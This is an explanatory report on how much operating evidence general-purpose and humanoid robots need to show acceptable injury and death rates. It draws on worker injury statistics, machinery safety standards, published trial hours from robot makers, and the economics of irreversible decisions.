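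Ecologists use this kind of reasoning to judge how much of a forest's wildlife a survey has missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a program to find faults. Each input corresponds to an animal caught, and each path through the program's code can count as a species. Böhme hypothesized that the rare species already found carry information about those still missing, and tested this on six security-critical programs with a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates had reasonably low bias and high precision and improved as the tests went on, even though the tool does not choose its inputs purely at random.

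Böhme also uses the estimate as an upper limit on the remaining risk when testing has found no errors. The first error would be new behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour in general. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) likewise uses the Good–Turing estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. For robots this limit would be weak. If the 500 one-off entries were kinds of behaviour rather than kinds of task, the limit would be 5% per task, while the rule of three gives 0.03% per task after 10,000 tasks without a dangerous failure.

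The estimate is more useful for showing how much of a robot's work its tests don't cover. Suppose a maker has tested every kind of task in the log so thoroughly that these tasks pose negligible risk, but 5% of future tasks will be of a new kind. If the robot fails dangerously in one new task in 1,000, it will fail dangerously in one task in 20,000 overall, however much more the maker tests the familiar tasks.

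The number of surprises that appear only once in a robot's log helps to show whether fixing problems one at a time will work. Suppose surprises make up 1% of tasks, so a log of 10,000 tasks contains about 100 of them. If there are only ten kinds of surprise, all equally common, each will have occurred about ten times, there will be almost no one-offs, and engineers can solve the problem by fixing those ten. If there are 100,000 equally common kinds, almost all of the 100 surprises will be one-offs, and fixing every one will prevent only 0.1% of future surprises. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated cars at Carnegie Mellon University, has warned that driving may have a heavy tail of rare surprises like this.

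The estimate depends heavily on what counts as one kind of task. If washing a cup in each new kitchen is a separate kind, nearly every task in a new home is new, whereas hardly any are if all washing-up is one kind. The estimate also assumes that future tasks come from the same distribution as past ones, which may not hold if owners give the robot harder jobs as they come to trust it or if the maker starts selling to hospitals.

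Figure's work at BMW, for example, involved loading the same sheet-metal parts day after day. It produced almost no one-off tasks, so the estimated chance of a new task on the next shift is correctly close to zero. BMW then gave the successor model, Figure 03, a different job. According to Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, the robot picks unsorted components out of large containers and sorts them into a trolley for the assembly line. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* adds that it pulls a heavy metal cart. None of this work appears in the old record, so the 1,250 hours give no bound on its risk, even before allowing for the change of robot and software.

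### What the published records cover

BMW, the customer, confirms Figure's main numbers: about 1,250 operating hours, more than 90,000 components and about 1.2 million steps. BMW says the work took ten months; Figure says eleven. Ten-hour shifts on five days a week would reach 1,250 hours in 25 weeks, so the robots cannot have worked full shifts throughout. Fortune (2025) reported that until March 2025 a Figure robot only practised outside production hours, and that BMW said a single robot worked at a time. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) counts two robots in the whole project.

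People had little reason to be near the robot during this work. A BMW spokesman told Fortune that the robot placed the parts inside a contained work cell, where another type of robot welded them. BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) lists revised safety concepts "with additional barriers and partitions" among the project's lessons. Neither company says how many of the 1,250 hours had a person within the robot's reach. Figure tracked how often a human had to pause or reset the robot, aiming for zero per shift, but has not published the count. These interventions matter because a person may have had to approach the robot, and some may have prevented a failure.

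BMW is still checking whether the job suits the new robot model. Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* reports that safety experts are reviewing clearances and spacing, but gives no operating hours.

Agility reports a much larger record, 65,000 hours with its humanoid Digit, but the company is the only source for that figure. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* repeats Agility's claim that the robots have shown they can work safely and reliably, but doesn't give the number of hours they spent near people. According to The Robot Report, Digit moved more than 100,000 totes, or storage bins, for the logistics company GXO in 2025. Agility describes its starting point as "structured industrial environments". The investment-research firm Sacra says Digit's work-cell kits include safety systems that make traditional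 fencing unnecessary, so some robots may have worked without physical barriers around them.

Agility now wants to use the robot differently. Le Fil Robotique's *Robot humanoïde Digit 5* (2026) describes the new model as a 129 kg machine for moving loads alongside employees. If the earlier robots had no dangerous failures, their record gives a 95% upper bound of one dangerous failure in about 21,700 hours. If people were in reach for 1% of those hours and will be in reach of Digit 5 for half of its hours, exposure per operating hour is 50 times higher, and the bound rises to one in about 430 hours. If no one was ever in reach of the earlier robots, their record gives no bound for Digit 5.

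The Chinese maker AGIBOT's record is far shorter. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that its G2 robot worked for 140 continuous hours on an electronics production line at Longcheer Technology, with a 99.9% success rate. This is a trade site's summary, and it does not mention barriers or remote operators. Even if there were no dangerous failures, 140 hours would show with 95% confidence only that they happen less than about once every 47 hours. The success rate does not improve this bound because it measures completed tasks.

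There is even less evidence for homes. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports Figure's claim that its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. The results show real progress in task success but include neither hours nor injuries.

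Remote operators make home records harder to interpret. In an article republished by Mondaq, a product-liability lawyer writes that 1X's household robot NEO works on its own about 60–70% of the time, and that a person with a virtual-reality headset controls it the rest of the time. He gives no source for the figure. If it is right, 10,000 hours in homes provide only 6,000 to 7,000 hours of evidence about the learned policy. Those are probably the easier hours, because operators are most useful when the robot cannot manage alone. If the policy later takes over the operators' share, its mix of tasks changes, and the earlier bound on its failure rate no longer applies.

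All these figures come from makers, customers or people writing about them. Shimel's review of the humanoid industry, *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026), labels such numbers by origin and warns against treating companies' success rates and productivity claims as audited results.

### The case for plain hours

Operating hours are still the best unit to start from. A robot's clock can record them, and nobody has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. Injury statistics for human workers also use hours worked, so an employer can compare a robot with the people who did the job before. A warehouse that runs a robot for 2,000 hours a year can also multiply the hourly failure rate by 2,000 to get the expected number of failures per year.

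A company can still pad the total with idle time. At BMW, the robot loaded three parts per cycle, so 90,000 parts took about 30,000 cycles. At Figure's target of 84 seconds per cycle, they would take 700 hours, little more than half of the 1,250 hours. The rest may have been waiting, slow cycles or practice. Waiting in an empty cell carries almost no risk, so a fleet that waits a lot has a lower injury rate per hour without being any safer at work. Counting only the hours when the robot is moving would fix part of the problem, but it would exclude time when a stationary robot could drop what it is holding.

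As A and B illustrate, the more serious limits are that total hours don't show who was nearby or what the robot was doing. A maker can still use hours as the unit if it labels each one with the type of task, whether a person was in reach, and whether the learned policy or a remote operator was in control. A buyer could then reweight the record to match their own workplace, which is impossible with only a total. Labelling needs little more than a job list and a few fixed sensors in a factory, but in a home it means recording what people do and where they are, which many families may reasonably refuse.

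## How low the failure rate should be

A target rate is the highest failure rate at which a regulator, an employer or an owner would let a robot operate. Statistics can help show whether a robot meets the target, but choosing the target means judging how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Those who set a target usually start from a risk people already live with, convert it to the robot's unit of exposure, and decide whether the robot should match that risk or stay well below it.

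Human workers are the usual starting point, because a general-purpose robot takes over jobs that people do now. Governments also publish injury rates per worker or per full-time year, which are easy to convert to hourly rates.

### Workers' injury and death rates per hour

American injury rates assume that a full-time worker puts in 2,000 hours a year, so 100 workers put in 200,000. For N injuries in H hours of work,

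injuries per 100 full-time workers = (N/H) × 200,000.

Private employers reported 2.3 recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). A case is generally recordable if it needs more than first aid or keeps the worker from normal duties. One hundred full-time workers work about 200,000 hours a year, so the rate is 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ cases per hour, or one in about 87,000 hours. By the rule of three, robots would need about 260,000 hours without an injury to show with 95% confidence that they injure people no more often than that. They would need 250,000 hours to show the same for the 2023 rate of 2.4 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, earlier release, 2026).

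Deaths are about 700 times rarer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) reports 5,070 deaths, or 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers. Rounded to 3 per 100,000 workers, each working 2,000 hours a year, that is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. Showing that robots match that rate takes 200 million hours without a death, or 40 years for 1,000 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year.

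Workplace accident rates in Europe give a different benchmark. For every 100,000 workers in 2024, the EU had 1.65 deaths and 1,359 accidents that kept someone off work for at least four days, according to Eunews' *Eurostat* (2026). Great Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), counted 126 deaths in 2025/26, or 0.37 per 100,000 workers. In a household survey, British workers reported non-fatal injuries at a rate of 1,870 per 100,000 a year, according to FarmingUK's *Agriculture records Britain's highest estimated workplace injury rate*.

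| Benchmark | Official rate | Rate per hour | Hours needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|---|
| US recordable cases, 2025 | 2.3 per 100 | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 260,000 |
| US cases with days off work, 2025 | 0.8 per 100 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 750,000 |
| EU accidents with four or more days off, 2024 | 1.36 per 100 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 440,000 |
| British self-reported injuries, 2023/24 to 2025/26 | 1.87 per 100 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 320,000 |
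| US deaths, 2024 | 3.3 per 100,000 | 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ | 180 million |
| EU deaths, 2024 | 1.65 per 100,000 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 360 million |
| British deaths, 2025/26 | 0.37 per 100,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 billion |

The European conversions are rough because they count 2,000 hours a year for every worker, though many work part-time. If the average were 1,600 hours, the hourly rates would be 25% higher and the required hours 20% lower.

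The largest operating record that any humanoid maker claims, Agility's 65,000 hours, is far too short to show that robots meet any of these benchmarks. If Agility's robots hurt nobody in that time, the 95% upper bound on their injury rate is 3.0/65,000 per hour, or about 9 injuries per 100 worker-years, which is four times the American average. Robots that injured people at the average rate would still have a 47% chance of injuring nobody in 65,000 hours.

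### Whose injuries the official rates count

Official rates count injuries to workers from every cause, including falls, strained backs and road crashes. They can't be compared directly with the rate that matters for a robot, which is how often it harms people.

The comparison is still useful. At the 2025 American warehousing rate of 4.4 injuries per 100 workers, a warehouse with 100 full-time workers has 4.4 injuries a year. If robots take over the work of 20 people and the rate for the other 80 stays the same, those 80 have about 3.5 injuries a year. If the robots injure people at the same hourly rate as the 20 workers were injured, they add about 0.9, which brings the total back to 4.4. The official rate is therefore roughly the threshold above which replacing workers with robots increases the number of injuries on the site.

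It is not break-even for the 80 people who still work there. They now suffer all 4.4 injuries, so their risk rises by a quarter, from 4.4 to 5.5 per 100. To leave them no worse off, the robots would have to injure them no more often than the 20 people did. Official statistics don't include that rate, and the rates for the nearest categories in the death records differ widely. The table shows each count of deaths divided by all the hours worked in the country, roughly 307 billion in the United States and 68 billion in Great Britain.

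| Deaths | Number | One death in | Hours needed with no death |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, all causes | 5,070 | 61 million hours | 180 million |
| Britain, people not at work who died in work-related incidents | 104 | 650 million hours | 2 billion |
| US, running powered equipment struck, caught or compressed the worker | 213 | 1.4 billion hours | 4.3 billion |
| US, contact with another person, nonviolent or of unknown intent | 6 | 51 billion hours | 150 billion |

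The required hours differ by a factor of more than 800. The six deaths from contact with another person set too strict a standard for harm by a colleague. That category leaves out deaths caused by a worker who reverses a truck into someone or drops a load on them, though it may include deaths caused by people who weren't colleagues. The figure for powered equipment, one in 1.4 billion, is much lower than the death rate per hour beside such a machine, because most workers spend little time near one.

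A site could also compare all injuries before and after the robots arrive. This avoids deciding who caused each injury, and it includes any benefit from robots taking over heavy or dangerous work. But a single site has too few injuries for the comparison. Suppose the robots lower the warehouse's rate by 20%, from 4.4 to 3.5 per 100. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 2,800 worker-years by the formula Kalra and Paddock used for cars, even if the old rate were known exactly. That is 28 years at this warehouse, or one year at 28 like it. Staffing and the pace of work would also change over that long a period or across that many sites.

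Studies of whole industries have more data and give mixed results. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) cites a German study in which exposure to robots lowered the physical intensity of jobs by 4% and disability by 5%. It also cites research on developing countries, where injury rates rose in the first years after robots arrived and fell later.

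Even for injuries to workers, the official rate depends on who reports them. According to HSE, British workers reported 2,070 injuries per 100,000 in 2024/25, while employers reported 209 per 100,000 employees. The gap is tenfold partly because employers have to report only the more serious injuries. EU workers die at half the rate of American workers, but have 1.7 times as many accidents with at least four days off as Americans have cases with any days off. Recording practices probably help explain this too. Eunews reports Eurostat's warning that very low injury rates in some countries may reflect under-reporting, while deaths are much harder to miss.

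Under-reporting makes the benchmark too strict if the robot's record is complete. If American employers log only half of all injuries, the true rate is 4.6 per 100 workers, and showing that a robot matches it takes 130,000 hours without an injury instead of 260,000. But the same employers would probably keep the robot's record, so it may also leave out injuries.

British and American death rates cover different kinds of accidents. The British figures leave out most transport accidents, as HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) explains, while transport incidents account for 1,937 of the 5,070 American deaths. Excluding transport deaths lowers the American rate to about 2.0 per 100,000, from 9 times the British rate to 5.5 times. The American deaths also include 410 overdoses and 263 suicides, which robots are unlikely to cause.

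An average over all jobs also hides large differences between them. Recordable cases in 2025 ranged from 0.3 per 100 workers in finance and insurance to 4.4 in transport and warehousing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Number and rate of fatal work injuries, civilian workers* gives 0.6 deaths per 100,000 workers for office staff in 2022 and 23.5 for farming, fishing and forestry. A robot that sorts post in an office would need a billion hours without a death to show that it matches the rate for office staff, while a robot on a fishing boat would need about 26 million to match the rate for its sector. The benchmark should come from the job the robot will do, because it would be odd to accept the death rate of fishing work from a robot in an office.

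Homes have no such benchmark, and the people at risk there include toddlers, guests and frail relatives who never agreed to work beside a machine. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates from a sample of hospitals how many people need emergency treatment for injuries involving each kind of product. These estimates include knife injuries but not the hours people spend using knives. A survey of how households spend their time could supply those hours. If people needed hospital treatment once in every 20,000 hours of cooking, a robot cook would have to work 60,000 hours without causing such an injury to show that it was as safe. Even then, the risks would differ, because most people cut during cooking are the cooks themselves, whereas a robot would injure other people.

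### What robots have done so far

The United States has counts of people hurt by robots but no rates. Suresh and colleagues cite 41 robot-related deaths at work from 1992 to 2017, about 1.6 a year, and 77 incidents with severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. For their own study, they searched 20 years of compensation claims from Ohio's state insurer for words such as "robot" and "cobot", and three reviewers read each of the 2,399 descriptions that matched. The reviewers confirmed 1,076 robot-related claims, about 54 a year. In 85% of these, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days of work, but six people were left permanently unable to work and one died.

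The study gives no injury rate because reliable employee counts were not available for all employers. It also doesn't count robots or the hours people spent near them. The 54 claims a year would amount to one for every 185 robots if the insured workplaces had 10,000 robots, or one for every 926 if they had 50,000. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, which Suresh and colleagues think may be partly due to better safety standards. The decline would be stronger evidence of that if they could rule out a fall in the number of workers covered.

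The true number of injuries was higher than the number of claims. The state insurer doesn't cover most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and some workers never file a claim. But many of the claims did not involve a dangerous robot failure. The robot had no power in 19% of the claims, and 21% involved overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts.

Most of these machines were fixed in place, and only 6% of the claims involved a mobile robot. General-purpose robots will move around among people, so the Ohio record is weak evidence of how often they will hurt someone. It does show that injuries happen outside normal production, as the early deaths did. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes three of those deaths. In 1979 a transfer vehicle crushed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan while he fetched parts by hand because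 the inventory system had a fault. In 1981 Kenji Urada climbed over a safety fence in Japan to repair a robot, and in 1984 an American operator crossed a safety rail to clear up scrap metal.

### Failure bands for safety functions

Engineers already work with target rates for one part of a robot. A safety function is a separate mechanism whose only job is to prevent a given harm, such as a monitored stop that halts the arm when someone comes too close. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. The more general standard IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels, or SILs, from 1 to 4. For functions that operate continuously or often, the levels correspond to these bands:

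| Performance level | SIL | Dangerous failures of the function per hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |
| none | 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

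Designers pick the performance level by considering how badly a hazard could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could avoid it. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, set performance level d as the default for a robot's safety functions.

The failure rates in the table can't be compared directly with death rates, because they count different events. In these standards, a "dangerous failure" means that the safety function can no longer do its job, whether or not anyone gets hurt. If a monitored stop breaks while the room is empty and a technician repairs it before anyone walks in, it still counts as a dangerous failure. So although the American death rate of 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ per hour falls in the band for level e, that doesn't mean a robot with level-e safety functions is about as safe as a human worker.

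A robot can also hurt someone while every safety function works perfectly. The stop does nothing about a blanket left on a heater or peanuts served to someone with an allergy. Suppose the stop fails once in 10 million hours and each failure leads to an injury, while the robot injures people in other ways once in 100,000 hours. The total rate is

10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁵ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

A stop ten times as reliable would lower the total by less than 1%, to 1.001 × 10⁻⁵. Safety functions help most where they cover the main hazard, as a stop does for a heavy arm that might hit someone.

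Engineers can reach these bands without testing each stop for 30 million hours because they calculate the stop's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts and from how the design backs them up. A relay fails in much the same way in thousands of machines, so its failure rate is well known. A learned policy has no parts with known failure rates, so engineers can't calculate in this way how often it will hurt someone.

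### Matching people or beating them

The argument for parity, which means accepting robots that are only as safe as people, is that waiting for safer ones also leads to deaths. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers and compared this with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in most of the scenarios they considered, because the cars replaced human driving sooner and kept improving.

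The argument depends on the machine replacing a risk that people already run. A warehouse robot that lifts heavy boxes does this, since lifting injures people. A household robot may instead add a risk, for example by cooking a hot meal in a home where people would otherwise have eaten sandwiches. The benefits and harms can also fall on different people. In the warehouse, the 80 who stay bear the risk, while the 20 who leave are spared.

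People tend to want machines to be safer than humans. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than today's, which matches the strictest target Strigini mentions. A survey about cars may not predict how people will treat a robot in their kitchen, but there is good reason to want a safety margin when the people at risk have not agreed to the risk.

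British safety policy already makes this distinction. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the regulator's guide to its decisions, suggests that workers should face a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 1,000, and members of the public who have a risk imposed on them at most 1 in 10,000. It treats 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both. For someone who spends 2,000 hours a year beside a robot, a yearly risk of 1 in a million is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about a thirtieth of the American death rate at work.

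A stricter target requires more evidence in direct proportion. For 1,000 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year with no such event, the time needed is:

| Target | Injuries (benchmark 2.3 per 100) | Deaths (benchmark 3.3 per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human workers | 19 days | 36 years |
| 5 times lower | 3 months | 180 years |
| 10 times lower | 6 months | 360 years |
| 100 times lower | 5 years | 3,600 years |

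A robot also has to be safer than the benchmark to have a good chance of passing a zero-failure test of parity. One that injures people as often as the benchmark has only a 5% chance of finishing the 260,000 hours without an injury. The chance is 22% at half the benchmark rate and 74% at a tenth of it. A longer test that allows a few injuries would give robots closer to the benchmark a better chance of passing, but more people would get hurt during the test.

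For injuries, the choice between parity and a target ten times stricter matters in practice, because a fleet of 1,000 robots working among people could show within six months that it meets either target if it hurt nobody. A regulator could therefore feasibly require the stricter one. For deaths, operating hours alone cannot show even parity within a robot's working life, so any confidence that a robot meets a stricter target has to come from other evidence.

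## How irreversible harm raises the required evidence

Irreversible harm is harm that no later action can undo, such as death, amputation or the loss of a unique object. By contrast, if a robot breaks a worker's wrist, the employer can pay for treatment and time off until it heals. A regulator has good reason to demand more evidence about irreversible harm because the tolerable rate is lower, a mistaken approval does more damage, and a long test may injure the people it is supposed to protect.

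### What counts as irreversible

A harm's severity is how bad it is, and a harm is irreversible if nothing can undo it. Severe harms are often irreversible, but not always. The Official Journal of the European Union's *EU Injury Severity Rating Table*, which grades injuries from 1 to 4, lists reversible damage to the nervous system at level 3, alongside irreversible damage to the liver or kidneys. Permanent blindness is level 3 in one eye but level 4 in both.

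Four cases test the definition:

- A broken finger usually heals. It is reversible, even if it hurts a great deal and keeps someone off work for weeks.
- A lost finger is irreversible unless surgeons can reattach it. Even then, some feeling or movement may never return, so reversibility can be a matter of degree.
- A destroyed heirloom is an irreversible loss that injures nobody. Insurance can pay its price but can't bring it back.
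- A kitchen fire can go either way. Builders can replace burnt cupboards, at great expense, but a person may also die in the smoke.

As the kitchen fire shows, the same mistake by a robot can cause reversible or irreversible harm. If a robot started a fire once per million hours and one in 50 of those fires killed or permanently injured someone, its rate of irreversible harm from fires would be one per 50 million hours.

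Irreversible harm also differs from a task failure that is hard for the robot to recover from, because harm is irreversible only if no one can restore what was lost. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that cancelling a task does not undo what the robot has already done. The paper describes a robot that moves a desk lamp and drags a glass pitcher off the table because the lamp's cord has caught on the pitcher's handle. The robot can't repair the pitcher, but the owner can buy another, unless it was one of a kind and had belonged to her grandmother.

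### A lower tolerable rate

Suppose an employer will accept an expected lasting loss of at most B per hour of robot work. If an injury causes a loss H, and treatment later restores a fraction r of it, the highest tolerable injury rate is

λ = B/((1 − r) × H).

In the formula, H represents severity and r represents reversibility. If two injuries are equally bad at first, but treatment restores 90% of the loss from one and none from the other, the employer can tolerate the treatable injury ten times as often. The formula puts all harm on one scale. Many people would refuse to do this for a death, but they would usually want an even lower rate than the formula allows.

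Lowering the tolerable rate of a harm by some factor raises the required operating time by the same factor. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that robots break someone's finger less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a broken finger. If the tolerable rate for lost fingers is ten times lower, the same demonstration takes 3 million hours without a lost finger. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year would accumulate 300,000 hours in about 22 days and 3 million hours in about seven months.

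Machinery standards indicate how much lower engineers set the rate in practice. ISO 13849-1 arranges its questions about severity, exposure and avoidance in a decision tree called a risk graph. In *Machine Safety*, lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) gives the two severity levels as slight, normally reversible injury (S1) and serious injury, meaning normally irreversible injury or death (S2).

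If the answers about exposure and avoidance stay the same, moving from S1 to S2 raises the required level by two steps. The last column gives the ratio between the highest failure rates allowed at the two levels.

| Exposure | Can people avoid the harm? | Reversible injury (S1) | Irreversible injury or death (S2) | Allowed failure rate falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom or brief | Sometimes | a | c | 33 |
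| Seldom or brief | Hardly ever | b | d | 10 |
| Frequent or long | Sometimes | b | d | 10 |
| Frequent or long | Hardly ever | c | e | 30 |

A paper guillotine is an example from the last row. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a guide from Germany's accident insurers, note that the operator's hands are constantly near the blade and that he could hardly pull them away in time. The guillotine's safety functions therefore need level e, which allows less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. If the blade could cause only injuries that heal, level c would be enough, which allows less than one in about 330,000 hours.

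The factor of 10 to 33 reflects both irreversibility and severity, because S2 combines them. The graph has no branch for an injury that is serious but normally heals. The word "normally" does let designers classify a hazard like the kitchen fire by its usual result, without predicting every outcome.

The related standard IEC 62061 scores severity from 1 to 4. In Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, death or the loss of an eye or arm scores 4, and a broken limb or lost finger scores 3. The guide labels scores of 3 and 4 irreversible and scores of 1 and 2 reversible. Most broken arms heal, so it is odd to label them irreversible. Aalto University's *Risk Estimation using IEC 62061* instead describes 3 as an incurable injury or the loss of a finger, and 2 as an injury that medical treatment can cure. By that wording, an ordinary broken arm would score 2.

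Describing an injury as irreversible rather than reversible can lower the allowed failure rate tenfold. Designers add scores for exposure, probability and avoidance to get a class, which is 12 in an example from Pilz's *Standards Functional Safety and Risk Assessment*. For class 12, the standard requires safety integrity level (SIL) 1 at severity 2, SIL 2 at severity 3 and SIL 3 at severity 4. Each higher SIL lowers the highest allowed failure rate by a factor of ten. The step from a reversible injury (severity 2) to an irreversible one such as a lost finger (severity 3) therefore lowers the limit by the same factor as the step from a lost finger to a death (severity 4).

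Both scales grade injuries to people, so neither applies to the heirloom. Tsai and colleagues note that ISO 13482, the standard for personal-care robots, also covers property and domestic animals where relevant.

These levels apply only to safety functions. If a regulator applied the same factor of 10 to 33 to a robot's overall injury rate, the 260,000 injury-free hours needed to match American workers would become 2.6 to 8.7 million.

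### More confidence

If a regulator wrongly approves a robot that injures people too often, it can withdraw the approval, but that doesn't undo the injuries already caused. Broken fingers mostly heal, so the mistake does less lasting harm than it would if the robot cut fingers off. The permanence of an injury is therefore a reason to want a lower chance of mistaken approval, separate from the reason to set a lower tolerable injury rate.

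Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% makes a robot exactly at the limit 50 times less likely to pass (0.1% instead of 5%), but requires only 2.3 times the exposure. For lost fingers, the required exposure rises from 3 million hours to 6.9 million. That is 23 times the 300,000 hours required for broken fingers at 95% confidence, because the rate limit is lower and the confidence level is higher.

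The longer test also fails more good robots. A robot whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance of passing at 95% confidence but only a 50% chance at 99.9%. To have a 74% chance of passing at 99.9%, its failure rate would have to be 1/23 of the limit.

A statistical confidence level accounts only for chance variation in the test sample. If there is a 1% chance that the test left out the one situation in which the robot is dangerous, raising the confidence level from 99% to 99.9% does not reduce that chance. Beyond some point, a regulator worried about irreversible harm gains more from checking that the test resembles real use than from adding test hours.

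### Harm caused by the test

A maker can test how often a robot breaks crockery and pay for the breakages, but in the same test for lost fingers, someone may lose a finger. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence runs long enough that a robot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would be expected to fail about three times.

| Robot's true failure rate | Expected failures over the full test | Chance of passing |
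|---|---|---|
| Twice the limit | 6.0 | 0.25% |
| At the limit | 3.0 | 5% |
| Half the limit | 1.5 | 22% |
| A tenth of the limit | 0.3 | 74% |
| A hundredth of the limit | 0.03 | 97% |

A robot exactly at the limit would sever three fingers on average over the full test, whether the limit is one finger in a million hours or one in a billion, because the test for the stricter limit is a thousand times longer. Stopping at the first failure reduces the harm, but a robot at the limit would still have a 95% chance of maiming one person, and a robot ten times better would have a 26% chance.

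A robot test adds harm only if it causes more injuries than would have happened without it. If the robots do warehouse work that people would otherwise do, and those people would have maimed colleagues just as often, the test adds no injuries. But when volunteers walk around the robots in a laboratory only for the sake of the test, all the resulting injuries are additional.

Sinha and colleagues call real-world safety testing "unsafe by definition". They also warn that training robots to behave safely may endanger people, because the robots need to learn from examples of dangerous situations.

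Testers can replace the irreversible harm with something harmless that happens under the same conditions. Tsai and colleagues propose a test in which someone interrupts a robot while it is rinsing paint out of a cloth, and later asks it to wipe a pale chair. The paint is washable and the chair is covered in replaceable white fabric, so researchers can measure the stain without causing lasting damage. A robot maker could similarly use a dummy hand with force sensors.

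Another way is to count milder events. Suppose the limit is one lost finger in a million hours, and at most one harmful contact in 100 results in a lost finger. It is then enough to show that harmful contacts happen less than once in 10,000 hours. This takes 30,000 hours without a harmful contact, instead of 3 million hours without a lost finger. A robot exactly at that limit would be expected to cause three harmful contacts and 0.03 lost fingers during the test.

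The result then depends on the ratio of one lost finger per 100 harmful contacts. To establish this ratio from injuries alone, the maker would need 300 harmful contacts without a lost finger, which would be inhumane. Force measurements on dummies are a better source. The ratio may also change if a software update prevents gentle bumps but not violent ones. Sinha and colleagues call for safety metrics that separate failures by severity, which would help reveal such a change.

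### The value of waiting

A regulator can also wait for more evidence before allowing an irreversible step. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by the economist Claude Henry the same year showed why waiting can be worthwhile. Both concerned decisions such as developing a natural area, but the same reasoning applies to robots.

Suppose a city must decide whether to allow the sale of a household robot, and that the robots stay in use once sold. They bring a benefit of 10 in the first year. After that, there is a 70% chance that they prove safe and bring a further 40, and a 30% chance that they prove dangerous and cause a loss of 60. If the city waits a year, it will learn from research whether they are safe.

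| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never allow sales | 0 | 0 |
| Allow sales now | 10 + 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 | 20 |
| Wait a year, then allow sales only if the robots are safe | 0.7 × 40 | 28 |

Waiting is better than allowing sales now, because it gives up a benefit of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 0.3 × 60 = 18. A city that compares only "now" with "never" will miss this and allow sales now. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call the avoided loss of 18 the quasi-option value and show that a decision-maker who ignores the chance to learn overlooks it.

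It is sometimes right to take an irreversible step without waiting, and Fisher and Hanemann stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed otherwise. If the chance that the robots are dangerous were below one in six, the expected loss would be below 10 and the city should allow sales now. Evidence gathered before the decision matters because it can change that probability. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the value of waiting mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right.

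The example also exaggerates how irreversible a release is, because a maker may be able to switch off dangerous robots remotely after a year. The city could then allow sales now and collect 10 + 28 = 38, minus the expected harm from the robots before anyone notices the danger. Waiting would be better only if that harm exceeded 10. For robots that a maker can recall, the reason to wait is to prevent irreversible injuries before the recall.

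Waiting has no value if it yields no information. A city that knew no more after a year would allow sales anyway, for an expected value of 28 − 18 = 10, and would have lost the first year's benefit. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that even the prospect of learning may not favour waiting if people are very unwilling to accept uneven benefits over time.

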